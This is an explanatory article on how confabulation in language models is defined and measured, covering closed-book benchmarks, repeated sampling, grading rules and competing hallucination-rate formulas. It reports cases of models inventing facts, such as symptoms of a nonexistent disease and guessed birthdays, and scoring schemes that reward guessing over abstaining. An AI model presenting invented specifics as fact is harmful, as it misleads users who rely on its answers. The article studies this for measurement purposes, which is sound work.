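# Measuring confabulation in language models: closed-book questions, repeated sampling, source checks and counterfactual prompts

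## What confabulation is and what a test of it can observe

A large language model is a program that writes text a small piece at a time, using probabilities learned from a very large body of human writing. The text is usually fluent whether or not it is true. *Where Confabulation Lives* (Ardoin, Cai and Wunder, 2025) tested Llama 3, a model from Meta, with prompts about real and made-up things. One was an ordinary medical question about the early signs of "Neuro-Osseous Flux Disorder", which does not exist. The model listed unexplained headaches, migraines and facial pain, often with numbness, tingling or weakness in the arms or legs, and supplied an abbreviation, NOFD. It should have responded that the name was unfamiliar.

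Researchers call such output a hallucination, which is content that a model presents as fact but that is either false or not supported by the source the model had to follow. Confabulation is the kind of hallucination in which a model invents specifics to fill a gap in what it knows or can recall. The list of symptoms is a clear case because there was nothing to know. A model that miscopies a date from a document in its prompt also hallucinates, but this isn't confabulation because the prompt contained the date.

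Whether an answer is false and whether it is unsupported are separate questions. The first concerns factuality, which is agreement with the world as outside evidence establishes it. The second concerns faithfulness, which is agreement with a document the model received, whether or not the document is true. Suppose a user pastes in a travel leaflet that lists Sydney as the capital of Australia, and asks what the capital is according to the leaflet. The answer "Sydney" would be faithful but false, while "Canberra" would be factual but unfaithful.

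The standard used to judge hallucination tends to depend on the task. Schmidtová, Calò and colleagues (2025), in *Do My Eyes Deceive Me?*, reviewed 64 experiments in which people judged hallucinations. Of these, 31 used summarisation, where the input document is the natural thing to compare with. Faithfulness to the input was by far the most common standard. Only seven papers checked answers against knowledge from outside the input, eleven left the standard unclear, and five gave no definition of hallucination. Two published figures for "hallucination" may therefore not be comparable.

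Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *HalluLens*, define hallucination as inconsistency with the model's input or its training data, and treat agreement with the world as a separate matter. For example, a model trained only on text from before the 2024 Games would name Tokyo as the host of the latest Summer Olympics. They would not call this a hallucination, because the answer is out of date but consistent with the training data. However, outsiders can seldom inspect a model's training data. Bang and colleagues take their questions from Wikipedia and assume that developers trained on it.

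### A disputed word

"Confabulation" comes from the Latin *fabula*, a story, and clinicians use it for patients with damaged memory who fill the gaps with things they have invented but sincerely believe. *Stranger than Fiction* (Bortolotti, 2017) describes Henry, who said he had been married for four months when it had been thirty years. When asked how he came to have four children, he explained that they were adopted. Kopelman (2023), in *Observations on the Clinical Features of the Wernicke–Korsakoff Syndrome*, gave one patient a clinical battery that has a close parallel in tests of models because it includes questions to which the right answer is "I don't know". The patient replied to one of these questions that Marilyn Monroe's father had been a chauffeur.

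Some writers on AI prefer "confabulation" to "hallucination" because it does not imply that a model has sensory experiences. *Confabulation* (2024) records this reason, along with the objection that both words liken software to people. The word has since acquired several conflicting technical meanings. NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024), from the US standards agency, applies it to all confidently stated false content, including output that departs from the prompt. Ardoin and colleagues use it only for invented facts about unknown entities.

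Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues define confabulations as answers that are both wrong and arbitrary, in that they change with irrelevant details such as the random seed (*Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, 2024). They deliberately exclude errors that a model repeats because its training data contained them. In their example, a model was asked for the target of the cancer drug Sotorasib. Under identical instructions, it sometimes gave the correct target, KRAS G12C, and sometimes KRAS G12D. Their measure, semantic entropy, rises as the sampled answers spread over more meanings.

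*What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (Kim, Gal and colleagues, 2026) uses the word in almost the opposite sense, although Yarin Gal is an author of both papers. It defines a confabulation as an error that persists however the question is rephrased or the instructions and sampling settings are changed, and in which the model's output never expresses doubt. If any of these changes produces the right answer, the paper calls the error a "semantic illusion", after the trick question about how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, which people answer with "two" although they know that it was Noah.

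The Sotorasib error is a confabulation under Farquhar and colleagues' definition but a semantic illusion under Kim and colleagues', because the model sometimes gives the right answer. A misconception that a model repeats under every phrasing is a confabulation only under Kim and colleagues' definition. The two definitions can agree when a model gives a different wrong answer each time. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3, an open model from China, for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to reply only if it knew. In three attempts it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January. The real date is in autumn.

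Clinicians define confabulation by the gap it fills. This definition leaves open whether the inventions vary or repeat, which can then be measured. It also has a drawback, because a tester sees only prompts and responses and cannot observe the gap directly.

### From a question to a graded answer

In closed-book question answering, the model gets no documents or search tool, so any facts it produces must come from its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. The model might do much better with a search tool, but the test would then also measure the search.

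A model does not hold a single answer to a question. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token, a word or part of a word, and the software draws one token at random according to those probabilities. This is sampling. A setting called temperature, *T*, controls how widely the draws spread, by turning each probability pᵢ into

pᵢ(T) = pᵢ^(1/T) / Σⱼ pⱼ^(1/T)

At T = 1 the probabilities stay as the model computed them. Lower temperatures favour the most likely token, and as T approaches 0 the software always picks it, which is called greedy decoding. Suppose the answer to the Sotorasib question depends on one token, with 60% on "C", which is correct, and 40% on "D". At T = 1, 40% of answers are wrong. At T = 0.5 the wrong share falls to 0.16 / (0.36 + 0.16), or about 31%, and under greedy decoding it falls to zero. If the two probabilities were swapped, greedy decoding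 would produce the wrong answer every time. A single greedy answer therefore shows which option is more likely but not by how much, and a share of wrong answers is hard to interpret without the temperature. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, drew eight responses to each question at T = 1, while Farquhar and colleagues used ten to compute their entropy.

A grader, which can be a person, a rule or a language model, labels each response correct, incorrect, partly correct or not attempted. It usually compares the response with a reference answer that the test's makers set in advance. Both the reference and the grader can be wrong. Bang and colleagues had a language model write questions and reference answers from Wikipedia pages, and found that 2.8% of the references were wrong in a subset they checked. Ardoin and colleagues used a language model to decide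 whether a response contained invented information, and it reached 95% accuracy against human labels. Even a correct reference can be hard to apply, because answers can differ in how specific they are. Farquhar and colleagues report a question about the launch of the broadcaster BSkyB's digital service, to which some sampled answers gave 1998 and others 1 October 1998. Their software counted these as different answers and so classified the model as uncertain, although either answer would be adequate for most purposes.

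An abstention is a response that declines to answer or states that the model does not know. Kalai and colleagues point out that most standard tests give a point for a correct answer and nothing for an error or an abstention. A blind guess at a birthday, with a 1 in 365 chance of being right, therefore has a higher expected score than an abstention, so a developer who tunes a model to such tests is teaching it to guess. Researchers seem to accept in principle that errors and admissions of doubt should be counted separately. Kim and colleagues surveyed 24 researchers who had written hallucination papers, and 23 thought so, but only four reported doing it in their own work.

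The measured rate of confabulation also depends on whether the prompt invites the model to abstain. Kim and colleagues tested two fairly small open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B, on closed-book questions and classified the ones they got wrong. When the instructions asked only for an answer, 36% of these questions met their definition of confabulation and 2% counted as expressed uncertainty. When an added instruction invited the model to reply "I don't know" if uncertain, confabulation fell to 4% and expressed uncertainty rose to 32%. The improvement is smaller than these figures suggest, because if no prompt variant produces the correct answer, a question stops counting as confabulation once the model expresses doubt under any one variant, even if it asserts falsehoods under all the others.

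### Why a wrong answer does not reveal its cause

A grader gives a wrong answer the same mark whatever the reason for the error. The model may never have stored the fact, it may have stored the fact but failed to recall it, or it may have learned a falsehood, such as the popular belief that people use only a tenth of their brains.

Calderon and colleagues designed a test to tell missing facts from failures of recall. In one of their examples, a model may fail to answer "Oasis" when asked which famous band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club, but still connect the two when the question starts from the band. For each of 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, they gave the model the passage that leads up to the fact and had it either complete the statement or answer a question about it. If more than half of the gradable responses to either task were right, they counted the fact as encoded. They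 then asked four questions without the passage, two in each direction, and counted the fact as known only if the model passed all four by the same majority rule.

OpenAI's GPT-5 and Google's Gemini 3 encoded 95–98% of the facts but could not recall 25–33% of them without intermediate reasoning. Across the study, letting models reason before they answered recovered 40–65% of the facts that they had encoded but did not know directly. The gap is partly due to the definitions, because a fact counts as encoded if the model succeeds on one of two tasks, but as known only if it succeeds on all four. The facts also came from Wikipedia, which developers are especially likely to train on, so the 95–98% figure probably does not apply to more obscure material. Still, these results suggest that models can get a fact wrong even when they have encoded it.

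A model can recall facts when asked about them separately and still fail to apply them when it has to choose an answer. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) describes a test in which models had to pick the correct candidate over a distractor, with separate questions on the two facts that settle the choice. One setting of Anthropic's Claude got both facts right for 76% of the items but still hallucinated on 19% of those. These cases made up 61% of all its hallucinations on the task.

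Detecting falsehoods that a model has learned requires different evidence. Repeating the question does not expose them if the model gives the same wrong answer every time. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) notes this weakness in detection methods that rely on agreement between responses. Rephrasing the question may not help either. Only checking the answer against the facts reveals the error, and even then it is debatable whether to call it a hallucination. Bang and colleagues class TruthfulQA, a well-known set of questions that draw out common misconceptions, as a test of factuality and not of hallucination.

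A correct answer under some phrasing is evidence that the fact is in the model, but no number of wrong answers proves that it is absent. Kim and colleagues treat their confabulation rate as an upper bound on the knowledge that prompting cannot reach, since another paraphrase might always succeed. Their labels stabilize after about ten paraphrases, which makes the method practical. A single correct answer is weaker evidence than it seems, though, because it may be a lucky guess. A model with a 5% chance of guessing right has a 79% chance of at least one correct answer in thirty independent tries. In their data, the median recoverable question drew a correct answer on only 17% of paraphrases for Gemma and 13% for Llama, and luck could account for some of that where a question has few plausible answers.

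### Four kinds of test

Researchers work around these limits by changing what the model receives or what they compare its answer with. Most tests follow one of four designs, and many studies combine them.

| Test | What the model receives | What counts as a failure | What the test cannot see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed-book questions | A factual question, with no documents and no search | An answer that contradicts the reference answer | Whether the fact was missing, out of reach or learned wrongly; whether a correct answer was a guess |
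| Repeated sampling | The same question several times, at a temperature above zero | Answers that differ in meaning or, where a reference exists, wrong answers among the samples | Without a reference, a falsehood that the model repeats every time |
| Source checks | A request for a longer answer, or a task based on a document | A claim that the chosen source contradicts or does not support | Errors in the source; the truth of claims on which the source is silent |
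| Counterfactual prompts | A prompt that differs from a truthful one in a single respect, such as an invented name, a false premise or an altered document | Details about the invented thing, acceptance of the premise, or an answer that ignores the alteration | How often the model errs on ordinary questions; whether it declines questions about real things just as readily |

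## Writing and grading a closed-book question set

A closed-book test needs questions, reference answers, a prompt and a grader. Changing any of these can change a model's score even if the model stays the same.

### From TriviaQA to SimpleQA Verified

The first widely used closed-book questions came from reading comprehension tests. TriviaQA (2017) pairs quiz questions with documents that contain the answers, and Natural Questions (2019) pairs real Google searches with Wikipedia pages. Researchers later withheld the documents to make the questions closed-book. By 2024 both sets were saturated, meaning leading models did too well on them to be told apart by score.

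Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*, presented SimpleQA, 4,326 short questions that OpenAI built to be hard for the models of its day. Annotators checked each question they wrote against four OpenAI models, mostly versions of GPT-4, and kept it only if at least one model answered incorrectly. OpenAI's o1-preview did best, with 43% correct, and GPT-4o got 38%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet got 29%, which suggests that the questions were hard for more than just OpenAI's models, although Claude declined to answer 35% of them.

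SimpleQA is repetitive and unbalanced. Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025), in *SimpleQA Verified*, found that 119 of its questions asked for the founding dates of Colombian municipalities and that nearly a third of all its answers were dates. They removed near-duplicates, balanced the topics and answer types, and corrected or dropped questions on which sources disagreed. They also dropped 809 questions because the websites behind them restrict how AI companies may use their pages. The final set has 1,000 questions. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro led at launch in September 2025, with 55% correct. By December, Google DeepMind (2025) was reporting 72% for Gemini 3 Pro, and newer models probably score higher. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), models now reach near-maximum scores within months on tests that were meant to stay hard for years.

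### Choosing and writing the questions

Test writers first decide which facts are worth testing. FACTS Parametric, a closed-book set in *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025), starts from questions that reflect the interests of many users. Wikipedia must also support every answer, so the facts were probably in the models' training data.

Each question should have exactly one right answer. In an example from Wei and colleagues, "Where did Barack and Michelle Obama meet?" could be answered with either "Chicago" or the name of a law firm. Their annotators had to ask "which city" or "which company" instead of "where", and "what year" or "what date" instead of "when". The answer also has to stay the same over time. A character's partner in *Grey's Anatomy* may change with each new season, so a question about the partner has to name the season. SimpleQA's questions also had to be answerable by the end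 of 2023, so that models with later training data would have no advantage.

Most makers then throw out easy questions, which keeps a test useful for longer but also lowers the score. In the last step of building SimpleQA Verified, Haas and colleagues started with a repaired set of 1,073 questions and removed 73 that three older models had all answered correctly. Gemini 2.5 Pro's score fell from 58.4 to 55.6. The score is an F1, which combines the share of all questions answered correctly with the share of attempted questions answered correctly. For a model that attempts nearly everything, it is close to the percentage correct. Arithmetic therefore accounts for nearly all of the drop, since 58.4% of 1,073 is about 627 correct answers, and taking away 73 of them leaves 554 out of 1,000.

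### How the rarity of a fact affects recall

Filtering for difficulty tends to leave obscure facts, which models recall much less well. Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, asked 38 models for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics. The topics ranged from energy, with more than eight million works in the OpenAlex catalogue, to school dropout prevention in rural areas, with 32. The automated service SourceVerify looked up each reference and scored how well its title, authors, year and other details matched a real publication. A language model judged whether the reference was relevant to the topic. The product of the two scores measured recall quality between 0 and 1.

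The main analysis used 16 models from four families, with between 1 billion and 405 billion parameters. Their results followed a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1:

quality = σ(1.48 log₁₀ P + 0.46 log₁₀ S − 5.19), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

Here P is the number of parameters in billions and S is the number of works on the topic. The curve explains 60% of the variance across 384 combinations of model and topic. Size alone explains 42%, and topic frequency adds the other 18 points. Putting numbers into the formula shows how much the choice of topic matters:

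| Parameters | Predicted quality, topic with 1,000,000 works | Predicted quality, topic with 100 works |
|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| 70 billion | 0.57 | 0.18 |
| 405 billion | 0.81 | 0.40 |

A tenfold increase in the number of works helps about as much as doubling the size of the model. A low score on a set of rare facts is therefore a poor guide to how often a model errs on ordinary questions. A set of rare facts is also better suited to comparing large models than small ones. The 8-billion and 70-billion models differ by 0.32 on the common topic but by only 0.13 on the rare one, where both do badly. The 70-billion and 405-billion models differ by a little over 0.2 on either topic.

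Some individual results match this pattern well. DeepSeek V4 Pro, which has 1.6 trillion parameters, scored 0.90 on climate change but 0.43 on rural school dropout. Larger models also recalled less-cited papers. The median number of citations for a correctly recalled paper was 2,419 for the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 and 806 for the 405-billion-parameter version. At the bottom of the range, a 1-billion-parameter Llama gave nine references on political science, eight of which were the same book by Robert Dahl with different publication years.

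The exact coefficients probably do not carry over to question sets, because a model asked for references can list famous ones, while a question fixes the fact the model must recall. The study is also correlational, and the number of published works is only a stand-in for training data that outsiders cannot inspect. Training matters too, since models of the same size differed in quality by up to 0.23. The general pattern that recall falls as topics become rarer is better supported, because it held for 37 of the 38 models.

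### Checking the answer key

For SimpleQA, a second annotator answered each question without seeing the first annotator's answer. Wei and colleagues kept the question only if the two answers matched and the supporting sources came from at least two different websites. A third annotator then answered 1,000 of the finished questions, and the automatic grader marked 56 of these answers wrong. Of those, 15 were grader errors and 13 were annotator mistakes, which left 28 with faults in the question or answer key. In one case, reputable sources gave different dates for Richard Nixon's retirement from the Naval Reserve. Another question asked when the Pacific National Exhibition, an annual fair in Vancouver, had shown John Lennon's Rolls-Royce, but the fair had shown it in two different years.

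This puts the error rate of the answer key at about 3%. That matters little when models get 40% of the questions right, but when a model scores 90%, mistakes in the key could account for almost a third of its apparent errors.

Haas and colleagues found more problems, removing 145 (12%) of the 1,218 questions that reached their check for conflicting sources. Conflicting sources do not always mean a wrong key, so the two figures measure somewhat different things. Their earlier filtering may also have raised the figure, because at several steps they had favoured questions that three models all got wrong. A question with a faulty key can look hard because the right answer is counted as an error. Anyone who selects questions for difficulty should therefore check the key again afterwards.

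### Fixing the prompt and turning search off

A bare question doesn't specify whether the model should guess, and models differ greatly in how often they do. The research group Epoch AI reports on its *SimpleQA Verified* page that, when it gave models only the question, Claude Haiku 4.5 declined to answer 82% of the time and Gemini 3.1 Pro 2%. In August 2026, after comparing nine wordings on 12 models, Epoch added an instruction that begins "This is a guessing game, not a test". The average share of questions that models declined fell from 15% to under 1%, and Epoch retired its old scores.

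Asking for guesses makes sense for Epoch, which reports only the share of correct answers, because it makes a low score much less likely to reflect caution. But the same prompt would be a bad way to measure confabulation, because any wrong guesses would be ones the tester asked for. AA-Omniscience, a newer test that penalises wrong answers, tells the model to say so if it does not know the answer, because "it is better that you say this than get the wrong answer". A model that still invents an answer does so after being explicitly told it could abstain.

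The tester also has to disable search and other tools, because models with them answer nearly every SimpleQA Verified question correctly, as Haas and colleagues report.

### Grading difficult answers

The simplest grader is exact match, in which a program compares the response with the key, ignoring capitals and punctuation. It takes little compute and always gives the same result, but it marks "23 October 2018" wrong if the key has "October 23, 2018". It also scores an abstention the same as an error. Some testers use a looser rule that accepts any response containing the key, but this can give a model credit for listing possibilities. In one AA-Omniscience example, the question is who first proposed a thought experiment about fake barns, and the key is Carl Ginet. The looser rule would accept the sample response, which says that the model does not know, but that it could have been Alvin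 Goldman or Carl Ginet.

A language-model grader receives the question, the answer key, the response and a set of written rules with examples. It handles differences in wording well, but someone still has to decide the rules. The table shows three difficult answers graded under three sets of rules.

| Question and key | Response | Exact match | SimpleQA rules | SimpleQA Verified rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
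| Day, month and year of an album's Gold certification: October 23, 2018 | October 2018 | Wrong | Incorrect or not attempted | Incorrect or not attempted |
| Names of Barack Obama's children: Malia and Sasha | Either Malia and Sasha, or Malia and Jackie, or Joey and Malia | Wrong | Incorrect | Not attempted |
| Governor of Assam from February to May 1949: Sri Prakasa | Sri Prakasa, who served until May 1950 | Wrong | Incorrect, on a strict reading | Correct |

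SimpleQA's guidance on the partly correct date is inconsistent. A response that leaves out part of the key without contradicting it should count as not attempted, but an example in the grader's prompt marks "Malia" alone as incorrect, although it too is only incomplete. AA-Omniscience has a "partly correct" label for answers at the wrong level of detail, which seems to fit the date, but its prompt marks the software version "1.5" as incorrect when the key is "1.5.0".

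The grade for a hedged answer depends on whether the response commits to one answer. Both versions of SimpleQA accept a response that says most people would name Malia and Sasha as Barack Obama's children, even if it adds that the model is unsure. They differ on responses that list several candidates without choosing one. Haas and colleagues changed the label for these from incorrect to not attempted, so a model that often lists guesses will appear to make fewer errors under the newer rules.

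The answer about the governor of Assam is correct but adds a wrong date. SimpleQA's original rules require that a response contain no incorrect information. The revised rules ignore anything beyond the direct answer unless it contradicts the answer key, so "Malia, Sasha and Susan" still fails, but the governor's wrong date does not count. This makes grading more consistent, but it also lets a model invent a detail alongside a correct answer without affecting its score.

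The rules for grading numbers can noticeably affect a model's score. One question asks how many UN Volunteers served in 2019, and the reference answer is 8,282. The original grader marked 8,333 incorrect. Haas and colleagues rewrote the answer keys to allow a margin of about 1% either way for medium-sized numbers and about 5% for very large ones, with no margin for small counts. Under the new keys, 8,333 was correct, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's score on the same 1,073 questions rose from 56.5 to 58.4.

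### Validating a grader against human labels

To validate a grader, a tester draws a random sample of responses from the models under test and has people label them by the grader's rules without seeing its labels. Two people should label some of the same responses, since a rule that people apply differently is unlikely to work well for a machine. The tester then counts how often each human label coincides with each grader label.

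The percentage of agreement can mislead. If 95% of responses are correct, a grader that marks everything correct agrees with people 95% of the time but is useless. Cohen's kappa adjusts for this:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement, and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance from how often each side uses each label. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. The useless grader scores 0 because its observed and expected agreement are both 95%.

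Smith and colleagues report both simple agreement and kappa for their two graders. SourceVerify agreed with human reviewers on 94.4% of 301 ratings of whether a reference was real. Chance agreement was about 50%, so kappa was (0.944 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50), or about 0.89. The relevance grader had 96.3% simple agreement when the labels were reduced to two, but its kappa was only 0.39 on the full scale of yes, partial and no. Nearly all the disagreements on that scale were between "yes" and "partial".

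In all 17 cases where SourceVerify disagreed with the reviewers, it had failed to confirm a real reference. It never passed a fake one, so these errors are more likely to have made the recall scores too low than too high. One of the study's authors co-founded SourceVerify, and the team left his ratings out of these figures.

Wei and colleagues did a more informal check of SimpleQA's grader. They read 300 graded responses, 100 for each label, and disagreed with only two. In their check of the key, however, 15 of the 56 third-annotator answers that the grader marked wrong were right. Grader mistakes were probably such a large share of those 56 because the third annotator made few real errors. The grader marked only about 15 of 960 correct answers wrong, or 1.6%. If it did so at the same rate for GPT-4o, this would account for only about 0.6 of the model's 61 percentage points of error. Grader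 mistakes thus become a larger share of measured errors as models improve, and a validation done on weak models may not hold for strong ones.

Random samples contain few hard cases, so Haas and colleagues also searched for them. They had the grader label each response ten times at the high temperature of 2.0. Then they read the responses whose labels were most divided. This exposed the problems with hedges, numbers and extra details, but estimating the grader's overall error rate still requires a random sample, which also lets a tester correct the final score for the grader's mistakes.

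### AA-Omniscience and the problem of leaked questions

AA-Omniscience, which the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis launched in November 2025, automates much of this work. It has 6,000 questions on 42 topics in six domains: business; health; law; software engineering; the humanities and social sciences; and science, engineering and mathematics. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) chose fields in which people increasingly use language models and which together account for 44% of US wages.

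An automated agent running on GPT-5 writes questions from authoritative documents, then revises or discards them, and people review the results. One draft question was which case had addressed "remoteness of damage" in contract law. Several cases might fit, so the agent narrowed the question to a Privy Council case decided in 2020. It discarded a question about when the documentation for Python 3.13 was last modified, because the answer is a fact about the document rather than programming. The makers also try the questions on models from many companies to make sure they are hard enough.

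Adding topics and replacing old questions is much easier with this approach than with SimpleQA's human annotators. But Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that questions written by GPT-5 may favor models from the same family. All the questions are in English, and many of the sources come from English-speaking countries.

The grader labels each answer correct, partly correct, incorrect or not attempted. For example, one question asks for the heating value of coal coke to one decimal place, and the answer key is 24.8. An answer of "24.8" is correct, "25" is partly correct, "28.0" is incorrect, and a statement that the model is not certain counts as not attempted. Jackson and colleagues chose a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash as the grader because it agreed with human grading better than three alternatives, but they give no agreement figures. The grading rules are not fully consistent. An answer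 of 28.1 million is only partly correct if the key is 28 million, but 100.2 million is correct if the key is 100 million.

GPT-5 got 39% of AA-Omniscience's questions right at launch, compared with 51% on SimpleQA Verified and 56% on FACTS Parametric, according to *The FACTS Leaderboard*. The choice of questions probably explains part of the gap. But the graders also differ, and AA-Omniscience's prompt lowers the share of correct answers by encouraging models to abstain.

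Version 1.1 followed in October 2026. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, the company removed saturated questions, added new ones and corrected ambiguous or wrong ones, leaving 3,000. It also changed the grader to GPT-5.6 Luna. Most models score lower because the questions changed, so scores from the two versions are not comparable. Even so, the top accuracy on the *AA-Omniscience v1.1* results page is 79%, for Claude Fable 5.2.

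The company also removed 600 questions that it had published with the first version. Published questions and their answers can leak into training data, and a model may then score well because it was trained on the answers. Epoch AI suspects that this happened with the model Qwen3-Max-Instruct on SimpleQA Verified. One way to look for leaks is to publish some questions, keep the rest private and compare a model's scores on the two sets. A model that was trained on the published questions should do better on those.

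Artificial Analysis made this comparison for 86 models when it launched version 1.1. Public and private scores had a correlation of 0.991, and the public scores were on average 0.2 points lower, on a scale from −100 to 100. If leaks had raised every model's public score by ten points, the correlation would still be close to 1, but the average difference would show the increase. The average could hide a large gain by a single model, but a plot of the two scores would show it.

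The result is reassuring about the test at launch but is weak evidence about later leaks, because few developers could have trained on newly released questions. For the first version, Jackson and colleagues also picked the public questions so that models would score about the same on them as on the full set. If the company did this again for version 1.1, that selection produced some of the agreement. Repeating the comparison with models trained after October 2026 would be a stronger test.

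## Turning graded answers into a hallucination rate

Once a grader has labelled every response, the tester has four counts: correct (c), partly correct (p), incorrect (i) and not attempted (a). Accuracy is the number of correct answers divided by the number of questions, c / (c + p + i + a). To calculate an error rate, the tester must also choose what to divide the number of incorrect answers by, and published hallucination rates use different denominators.

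### Three denominators

| Rate | Formula | What it estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Errors per question | i / (c + p + i + a) | How often a question leads to a false answer |
| Errors per attempt | i / (c + p + i) | How often an answer is false, when the model gives one |
| Errors per miss | i / (p + i + a) | How often the model gives a false answer when it fails to give the right one |

A "miss" here is any question that the model did not answer correctly, including those it declined. AA-Omniscience uses errors per miss, which Jackson and colleagues call the hallucination rate. They also combine right and wrong answers in a single figure, which Artificial Analysis now calls the net score:

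net score = 100 × (c − i) / (c + p + i + a)

A correct answer adds a point, an error subtracts one, and partly correct answers and abstentions score zero. The overall score ranges from −100 to 100, and a model with as many errors as correct answers gets 0.

In early December 2026, Artificial Analysis listed Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, at its Max setting, as the leader on version 1.1 of the test, with 79% accuracy and a net score of 67. The difference means it got about 12% of the questions wrong. It missed 21% in total, so its errors per miss were 12/21, or about 57%. Its errors per attempt were about 13% if none of the other 9% were partly correct, and 12% if all of them were. The same grades therefore give a "hallucination rate" of 12% if errors are divided by all questions, or 57% if they are divided by misses. These rates are calculated from rounded figures, and rounding alone means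 that errors per miss could be anywhere from 51% to 63%.

Artificial Analysis (2026) published more detailed figures for the previous model, Claude Fable 5.1 at its max setting. On version 1 of the test, the model attempted 93.4% of questions and got 67.2% right, with a hallucination rate of 72.6%. Multiplying that rate by the 32.8% of questions it did not get fully right gives wrong answers on 23.8% of all questions, or 25.5% of attempts. The net score should then be 67.2 − 23.8, or about 43, which matches the version 1 results page accompanying the paper by Jackson and colleagues. The announcement describes the 72.6% as the share of questions not answered fully correctly that the model attempted, but that share would be 80%, because attempts include partly correct answers.

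The news item *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks* makes a more serious denominator error. It defines the AA-Omniscience rate as incorrect answers divided by total answers, but reports 54% accuracy and an 88% rate for Gemini 3 Pro Preview, which can't both be shares of the same total. If the denominator is instead the questions the model didn't answer correctly, the model gave wrong answers to about 40% of all questions, which fits the net score of 13 in the same article.

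### How the choice of rate changes a comparison

The table below gives all three rates for five models. The accuracy figures are published, and so are the errors per miss for every model except Claude Fable 5.2. The rest are calculations from published figures, most of them rounded. For Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-5 and Claude Haiku 4.5, errors per attempt leave out partly correct answers.

| Model and setting | Test version and date | Accuracy | Errors per question | Errors per attempt | Errors per miss |
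|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Max) | 1.1, December 2026 | 79% | 12% | 13% | 57% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (max) | 1, September 2026 | 67% | 24% | 25% | 73% |
| GPT-5 (high) | 1, November 2025 | 39% | 49% | 56% | 81% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1, November 2025 | 16% | 22% | 58% | 26% |
| MiniCPM5-2B | 1, September 2026 | 8% | 20% | 69% | 22% |

GPT-5's rate of errors per miss was 81% and Claude Haiku 4.5's was 26%, but each model was wrong slightly more than half the time when it gave an answer. Haiku made fewer errors overall because it answered far fewer questions. Errors per attempt is more useful for deciding whether to believe an answer, while errors per miss is a better guide to how a model behaves when it doesn't know.

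Errors per miss can also rise when a model improves. Suppose Claude Fable 5.2 learned the answers to the 9% of questions that it declined or answered only partly. Its accuracy would rise to 88% and it would make no new errors, but its hallucination rate would go from 57% to 100% because every remaining miss would be an error.

This affects Artificial Analysis's overall Intelligence Index, a widely used ranking. In the current version, accuracy on this test has a weight of 10% and the non-hallucination rate, which is 1 minus errors per miss, has a weight of 5%. Learning those answers would add 0.9 points for accuracy but subtract about 2.1 for hallucination, so the model's index score would fall by more than a point even though it knew more. The net score, by contrast, would rise from 67 to 76.

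### Low rates from models that decline

In September 2026, MiniCPM5-1B in its non-reasoning mode had the lowest hallucination rate on version 1 of AA-Omniscience, at 1%. The next lowest rate was 12%. MiniCPM5-1B is a one-billion-parameter model from the Chinese lab OpenBMB. On the model's page on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, a user asked why such a small model was beating the leading ones and whether the result was a mistake. The developers replied that it was not necessarily a mistake and that a small model can get a low rate by often refusing to answer. They advised reading the rate together with accuracy and the share of questions answered.

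The model's accuracy was close to zero. Artificial Analysis' *OpenBMB has released MiniCPM5-1B (Non-reasoning), the leading 1B open-weights model* (2026) gives a net score of −1 and notes that the model declined the vast majority of questions. A 1% rate means it was wrong on roughly 1% of questions, and the negative net score means it was right on fewer. Allowing for rounding, its accuracy was at most about 1%, and at least 60% of its answers were wrong, excluding partly correct ones. The rate is therefore low almost entirely because the model declined to answer.

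Declining to answer was still the better policy for a model with so little knowledge. Other models with fewer than two billion parameters answered many more questions and got net scores between −70 and −89. The 1% fairly measures the model's restraint, but the user mistakenly took it as a measure of knowledge.

OpenBMB's larger MiniCPM5-2B is a milder case. According to Artificial Analysis (2026), it attempted 29% of the questions and got 8% right, with a net score of −12. Its hallucination rate was only 22%, although about 69% of its attempts were wrong.

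In early December 2026, the lowest rate on version 1.1 was 4%, shared by Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at its Medium setting and Gemini 4 Argon at High. The small LFM3-1.7B came next with 8%. Carbon's low rate can't be mostly luck, though it doesn't show how much Carbon knows. Carbon's net score was outside the top three and therefore at most 64, so its accuracy was no more than about 66%, at least 13 points below Claude Fable 5.2's. But Carbon was wrong on at most about 4% of all questions, compared with Fable's 12%. The share of Carbon's attempts that were wrong depends on its accuracy. It would be about 3% if Carbon got 60% of the questions right and 26% if it got only 10% right.

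### Accuracy can hide what kind of failure occurred

Accuracy alone has the opposite weakness, because it does not separate refusals from invented answers. *The Character of Confabulation*, a 2026 paper at the machine learning conference ICML, points out that a model that refuses two-thirds of questions can have the same accuracy as one that confidently invents answers to two-thirds. It proposes classifying the failures using Michael Kopelman's 1987 distinction between two kinds of confabulation in patients. Spontaneous confabulation is confident, elaborate and coherent, while provoked confabulation consists of shorter wrong answers to direct questions.

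The paper uses three measurements as proxies for the clinical features. Low entropy in the model's token probabilities, which occurs when one continuation is much more likely than the others, indicates confident delivery. An elaboration ratio indicates how much story surrounds the answer. The gap between the model's stated and actual confidence indicates failed self-monitoring. Together, these measurements sort each response into one of six categories. The sorting agreed with 50 manual labels at a kappa of 0.71, which is good but well short of perfect.

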